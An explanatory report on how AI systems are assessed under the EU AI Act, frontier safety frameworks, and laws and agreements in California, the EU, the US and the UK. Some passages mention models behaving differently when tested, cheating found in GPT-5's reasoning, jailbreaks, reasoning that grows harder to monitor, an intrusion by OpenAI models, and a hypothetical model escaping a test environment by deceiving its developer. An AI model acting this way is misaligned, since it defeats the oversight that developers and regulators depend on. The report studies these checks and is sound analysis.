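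EN 18286, the EU's first AI standard, mainly helps a provider meet Article 17, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". The hiring company could follow it and gain a presumption that its procedures are adequate, but not that its rankings are fair. The standard therefore supports a process audit, while the standards that would help with a product test are still missing.

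Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominate the writing of AI standards. It asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the standards committee. The Commission had already told the group that it held no documents showing which organizations the experts came from.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft or vote. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the act's requirements, but it says it may not interfere in the technical content. The consumer organization ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

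Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", but it would have no special legal status until the Commission cited it. The Commission's review should stop a standard that bad. It is a weaker safeguard against a competent standard that leaves out an expensive test, particularly if the Commission does not know which drafters work for companies that would have had to pay for the test.

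### What authorities may demand after sale

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the act. If the hiring company had also developed the language model behind its program, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead.

An authority can demand the technical file and the data that the company used to train and test the program. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Under general EU product law, it can also visit without notice, obtain a product under a false identity and test it. These powers go well beyond what PIP's notified body was required to do.

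The AI Act gives authorities the power to inspect, but unlike the current medical device rules, it sets no minimum frequency of visits for systems under internal control. An authority could go years without opening the hiring company's file.

If the authority finds that the program breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. It can also reclassify a program that the provider wrongly called low-risk, and must fine a provider that did so to avoid the rules. For most breaches by a provider, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for smaller firms.

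Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get documents. Under the 2026 regulation, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary. If the documents don't show whether a tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organize a technical test.

### What changed in 2026

The act now takes effect in stages, and only the first four dates below have passed.

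| Date | Main rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, such as on manipulative AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including market surveillance |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
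| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

Article 43 has formally applied since August 2026, because the European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three parts of the chapter on high-risk AI. But the postponed parts define high-risk systems and require providers to have them assessed, so Article 43 has no practical effect for now. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

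Systems already on sale when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the hiring company launched its program in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, and then to avoid improvements or describe them as minor. Software companies update their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption eventually, but they will be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

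The regulation also reduced some duties. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt still has to register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps", may use a simpler technical file. The regulation moved machinery out of the act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

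The least noticed change may be the one to fines. With 400 employees, the hiring company is a small mid-cap. Before the amendment it faced a maximum of 15 million euros. It now faces the lower of the two limits, which is 3 percent of 60 million, or 1.8 million euros. A company that cares only about money will skip a safety measure unless:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > money saved

If a company could save 200,000 euros by skipping proper bias tests, a fine of 15 million euros would deter it even if the chance of a fine were only 1.4 percent. With a fine of 1.8 million, the chance would have to be above 11 percent.

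When a system under the AI Office needs outside assessment, the Commission now assigns the work to a notified body. This makes the assessment more independent, although the provider still pays. Gujarat's reform also took the choice of auditor away from the companies. The EU change will mostly affect biometric systems and will not apply to hiring tools.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics object most strongly to companies judging risks to people's rights. Customers injured by an unsafe lift will complain, but an unfair hiring tool harms rejected applicants, while the employers who bought it may be satisfied. There is also no agreed limit on unequal treatment, so two honest companies could draw different conclusions from the same test.

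Some deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, must make their own assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. A public hospital that used the ranking program would have to assess it, but a supermarket chain that used it on far more applicants would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026.

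Defenders of self-certification answer that outside assessment costs money and that Europe lacks people who can do it. The Commission estimated in 2021 that verification would cost a provider about 3,000 to 7,500 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. If that is roughly right, cost is a poor objection, and the shortage of assessors is a better one. In 2024, the EU's lawmakers explained that outside assessment should be limited at first because existing certifiers knew product safety but had little experience of the different risks in areas such as hiring. The 2026 regulation lets some notified bodies for other products assess AI before they are separately designated to do so, which suggests that lawmakers still expected a shortage.

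The third defense of self-certification is that penalties after sale will keep companies honest. This works best when the harm is visible. A surgeon can see a ruptured implant, but a job applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the hiring program treated a whole group unfairly. The evidence is in the records of many applicants, which employers and the provider hold. Complaints will therefore reveal little, and authorities would have to test hiring tools on their own initiative.

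Authorities could test a hiring tool fairly easily by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the rankings. Coglianese and Crum's exception for narrow applications implies that such a tool is poorly suited to oversight that relies mainly on process. Requiring every provider to use a notified body seems premature while assessors are scarce, but authorities could test products regularly without waiting for more notified bodies.

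### Evidence so far

The high-risk rules have not started to apply, so there are no records yet of compulsory self-assessments, or of fines for faulty ones, for measuring how often providers assess their systems correctly. The Commission will eventually need such evidence, because the act allows it to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas after considering how well internal control has worked.

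In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft act. It rated 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40 percent. The final act and the later guidelines are clearer in places, so the share of doubtful cases may now be smaller. But if specialists without a product to sell were unsure that often, providers will have many chances to resolve doubts in their own favor.

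New York City offers a closer comparison for automated hiring tools. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use them to publish an independent bias audit, but each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might have had no such tool or judged its tool exempt.

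The EU database should remove part of this uncertainty, since providers must register the Annex III systems they consider exempt. Anyone will be able to count these claims and see which exemption each provider relied on. The reasons will no longer be public, so an authority that wants to know how honestly companies classify their systems will have to sample entries and request the full assessments.

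## Frontier safety frameworks and the developers' record

The EU's self-certification rules for uses such as hiring do not apply yet, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been assessing their own models for years. They do so under frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards those require. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first in September 2023. A year later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted four, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic, although sixteen companies had promised to publish one.

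The developers wrote these rules voluntarily and can change them, although newer laws, covered in the next section, require some companies to follow what they publish.

### How a framework works

A framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model had them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The others concern help for expert teams designing new weapons of this kind, AI in sensitive positions that could sabotage its operators, and AI that greatly speeds up research, including AI research.

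Staff then have to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. They can't let a student try to build a weapon, so they rely on substitute tasks and expert judgment, and someone has to interpret the scores. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

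Each threshold comes with safeguards. Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections for the lowest threshold. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exemptions for trusted users who need them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) and protects the model's files against theft.

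Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models already posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it as well.

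The board also approves changes to the policy, and Anthropic records them in a public log. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. By design, this process audit does not examine whether the models are safe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability and rates the dangerous levels of each as High or Critical. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts models into numbered risk tiers in four categories. OpenAI (2026) explained that the newer document shows how its practices fit legal requirements, while the older one remains the foundation.

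| Danger | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Tiers, also for nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Tiers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | No separate category |
| AI that sabotages or escapes control | Threshold | Not tracked | Tiers |
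| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Tiers |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

These differences matter because a company can follow its framework perfectly and still not measure a danger that a competitor considers serious. If the company's tests and its referee's audit both cover only the dangers on the framework's list, both will miss any danger the list omits.

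### Promises the companies changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have each revised their rules several times. Anthropic explains each of its changes in a log. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, reports OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion from its rules.

| Date | Change | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests fully every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
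| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | The problem needs a response from society |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse |
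| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to hold models back until risks are acceptable | A lone pause could let less careful developers set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic won't count its research threshold as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | Such a trend might simply continue, without runaway acceleration |

Some of these reasons are good. A company may well learn more from a test every six months than from a hurried one every three. But the commentary's objection to the persuasion change seems right. OpenAI's original Critical level described a model so persuasive that society could hardly be expected to cope unaided, so the company still had reason to measure how close its models were to that level.

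The most important change came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

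OpenAI had given itself a similar exception a year earlier. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

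The argument about competition has some merit, because the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and three careless ones continue. But each company can make this argument about the others, and then none of them stops. A regulator with power over all of them could solve the problem, and Anthropic itself recommends one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain promises it won't honor, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the original idea in 2023 recalls that a firm rule was supposed to create urgency, because if a company can't train a more capable model until it has better safeguards, everyone who wants the new model also wants the safeguards.

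Anthropic now hopes to create that urgency with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison was demanding, but Anthropic assessed the result itself.

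### From a test result to a release

OpenAI took its Astra model through the steps of its Preparedness Framework partly in public. In the first week of August 2026, internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

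On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from the tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Although it had not shown that Astra met the definition, it treated its uncertainty as a reason to act, which is the safer way to handle an ambiguous result. Boeing did the opposite when it kept its assumption about how quickly pilots would react, even though a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds.

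The next day OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it was moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, adding protection for the model's files, and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Monitors would read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training, and trigger a security response to risky actions. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

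OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra about a month later and rated it Critical. A Critical rating allows release if the company judges its safeguards sufficient, but the August announcement contained no test scores and no standard that the safeguards had to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from 2025, had already argued that the framework was a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Outsiders could see OpenAI take the steps its framework called for, but they could not tell from the announcement how it would judge whether Astra was safe enough to release.

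### Safeguards that came before harm

Self-assessment has led developers to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company post. The following month, OpenAI described stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Both companies acted before the laws that now back their frameworks took effect, and before any known catastrophe with these models.

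The Astra controls are a less clear case, because OpenAI may have been reacting to a recent embarrassment as well as to a worrying test result. Other OpenAI models had already broken into another company's systems in July (a later section describes the intrusion).

Nobody can say how many attacks these measures prevented, because a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in the same month that it activated the protections. Its reasoning about jailbreaks was plausible. But when a company can revise a standard just before it has to meet it, the standard becomes easier to meet and outsiders have more trouble telling good reasons from convenient ones.

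On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its current policy explicitly allows it to pause even when no commitment requires it to. The pause is evidence against the view that weaker promises must mean less restraint, although a company that pauses voluntarily can usually resume when it chooses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and describes the company's own measures as first steps toward such rules (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

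### Breaches the developers admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy, possibly without the policy update this required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.
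- The tests in one area were not designed to show that a model was as far below the threshold as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the tests that were three days late. The third is more serious, because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability can miss what it is meant to find. Anthropic began to track the missing techniques, but it dealt with the late tests by doubling the interval between tests, and with the last problem by no longer requiring a precise safety margin. It argued that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably, which may be true, but it still dropped the requirement when it could not meet it.

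In a more worrying disclosure in August 2026, Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The company had activated its strongest protections for this area, but took most of a year to discover that they were incomplete.

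### The missing risk tiers

In the best-known complaint about a missing report, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its May Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said it would assess each new model in four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, gave any tiers.

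Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

OpenAI's reply is stronger for some risk categories than for others. It published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. For those risks, OpenAI may have omitted little more than the tier's label. But the framework does not track loss of control or manipulation, so an assessment under it cannot replace the tiers for those risks. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. If so, releasing them could settle much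 of the factual dispute, although a court or regulator would still have to decide what the law required.

The Midas Project found the omission by comparing a published promise with published reports, which required no special access. This method can show that an assessment is missing, but not that a published assessment is wrong.

### When outsiders checked the developers' conclusions

Finding a wrong assessment requires access to the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and helped develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks, has had more of that access than most outsiders.

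In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

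METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic therefore reached what seems to be the right answer before it had good enough evidence, and the same method could just as easily have cleared a more dangerous model.

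METR also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it could replace researchers altogether. By the summer, this had become the main point of disagreement.

### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's policy counts the research threshold as crossed if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double their former pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a case in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall. If the pace is *a* times the normal one, then:

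gain in one year = 9^*a*

A doubled pace therefore means an 81-fold gain.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. The measure is too uncertain to settle such a small difference, so the public statement was accurate as a central estimate but gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

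In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. Cotra disagreed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but was writing in her own name in November, and she had not seen the private evidence.

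METR published its wider assessment on the same day as its review. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In an earlier version of the filing, the company had admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

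The threshold also determines when outsiders must check Anthropic's work. Its policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the research threshold. In August the company believed its models had not crossed it, so the review was optional. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded one but had not. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access anyway. But under this rule, a company that underestimates its own progress can avoid the review most likely to correct the mistake.

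METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. That concern is sensible, particularly for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment. Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

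Outside testers also depend on what developers tell them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. But METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence in the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on the company's information to audits that could rule out serious deception. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level.

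### Why a good framework is weak evidence

A reviewer can score a framework on whether it has clear thresholds, named decision-makers and outside review. The score measures how good the rules are on paper. Buhl and colleagues explain that even perfect compliance would not settle whether a model is safe, because the company may have set its thresholds in the wrong place. The company must therefore also show why a model that stays below them is safe enough.

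A framework's score can also miss a change in the developer's conduct. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would have earned credit in May 2026 for including loss of control. By September, OpenAI had made three releases without a published tier, but the score would have been the same because the document had not changed. Conversely, a reviewer who rewarded firm promises would have marked Anthropic down in February 2026 for dropping one, even if GovAI is right that an honest statement is better than a promise the company would break.

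Toffel and Short's point that any company can adopt a code of conduct applies to frameworks too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of careful developers and 70 percent of careless ones publish an impressive framework, while half of careful developers and a tenth of careless ones would find and disclose an embarrassing fault in their own safeguards. A careful developer would then be only about 1.3 times as likely as a careless one to publish such a framework, but five times as likely to disclose such a fault. By that reasoning, Anthropic's admission about its classifiers is better evidence of its candor than anything in its policy, though it is also evidence that its protections had been weaker than it believed.

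## What officials and outside auditors may check at frontier developers

METR could challenge Anthropic's estimate of its own progress because Anthropic chose to show it the figures. A regulator with legal powers would not need a developer's permission, but few governments have them yet. California requires developers to publish and report certain information under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The US federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed in September 2026. The UK has an expert testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law that requires developers to let it test their models.

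| | What outsiders see | Who can test models | Power to stop a model | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published frameworks and reports; officials also receive confidential summaries and incident reports | Testers the developer invites | None | $1 million |
| EU | Documents that the Commission's AI Office demands | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The AI Office can request a restriction or recall | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
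| White House agreement | What each company shows the auditor it hires | That auditor, if the company agrees | None | None |
| UK | What developers volunteer | AISI, by agreement | None | None |

### California's reporting law

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the final days of the bill's passage, lists these duties and explains what lawmakers had removed.

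A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft and the use of outside assessors. The law does not set a standard for any of them, so a developer could cover the use of outside assessors by stating that it seldom uses them.

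With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers depends on this link between the law and the company's own framework.

A model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it sabotages the company's own systems. Large developers therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but they are now confidential.

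Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. If a model broke out of a test environment and copied itself to an outside server, but engineers shut it down before it hurt anyone, the escape would not count as a loss of control under the law, which requires a death or injury. The developer would still have to report the escape if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the escape meets these conditions.

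According to the committee, lawmakers deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. US medical device makers, by contrast, must report malfunctions that could cause harm. Philips still sent the FDA far too few reports about its foam, so a broad duty doesn't guarantee honest reporting. But a regulator can at least object when a company ignores one, and near misses are most of the evidence anyone will have about a rare disaster.

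The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives. The committee's list of provisions includes no power for the office to visit a developer, test a model or stop a release. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. An employee could reveal a test result that the company played down in its summary, much as a Boeing engineer could have told the FAA about the 10-second simulator test.

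Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer that saved $2 million by cutting a test short would still gain $1 million after paying one maximum penalty, even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

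California's Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year, beginning in January 2027. Its reports will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will not learn how often each developer reports incidents. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

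The AI Office has the strongest powers of these referees. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) says it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the AI Act, the office can test a model when the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a Europe-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests and ask for access to the source code. It can therefore test the product as well as audit the process. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for refusing to cooperate.

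Most developers will first deal with the office through its Code of Practice, which they can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

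Martino Lena objects that the code specifies the steps at which a developer must disclose something but lets the developer decide what is relevant. She illustrates this with OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could carry out dangerous tasks, but Astra has been trained to refuse them. A refusal does not show whether the model could have succeeded, and OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

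The way a tester counts refusals can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70 percent if refusals count as successes, 40 percent if they count as failures and 57 percent if the tester leaves them out. If the danger threshold were 60 percent, the model would cross it only when refusals counted as successes. OpenAI chose this cautious option and disclosed it, but Martino Lena points out that OpenAI did not describe it in its report as a choice about which error to prefer, and no rule required OpenAI to say so.

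In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. More testing would not settle whether that was acceptable, because the answer depends on a judgment about how much monitoring the public can do without, which the developer currently makes.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgments arise. Each developer would then have to state what it decided at each point and why. Officials could compare the answers and question any developer whose choices stood out. This would require few resources and help examiners see where to look. But companies could also treat it as paperwork, giving answers that look good whether or not their decisions were sound. The office can reduce that risk by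 using its testing power, for example to rescore a developer's results with refusals treated differently.

### Promises at the White House

The Joint Commitment asks much less of developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it after meeting President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority, submit to outside assessment and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the administration announced no means of enforcement.

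The agreement had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the companies then accepted:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
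| 31 January 2027 | An attempt to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance |

The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that auditors normally check. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards but would then be auditing rules it had helped write. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it can choose an undemanding one, as manufacturers of breast implants or hip replacements could in Europe.

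Some auditors want stricter rules for themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell assurance services and would gain from a larger market for accredited audits. Their argument is still sound, since the Gujarat experiment found that auditors reported pollution far more accurately once plants no longer chose and paid them.

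Others see the agreement as a reasonable beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the meeting that the agreement was a start and that the companies would do more.

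The administration may also have more influence than the agreement suggests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". A company that wants government contracts or fears an investigation may treat such a warning as an order. But informal pressure depends on who holds office, and the public can't easily tell what officials asked for or whether they got it.

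### Testing by invitation in the UK

AISI can learn a good deal about frontier models without legal powers, but not everything. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident, and no one has to act if it thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does.

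According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI, a government tester, access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it, which was more access than any law required. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but the public's protection depended on the company's judgment each time.

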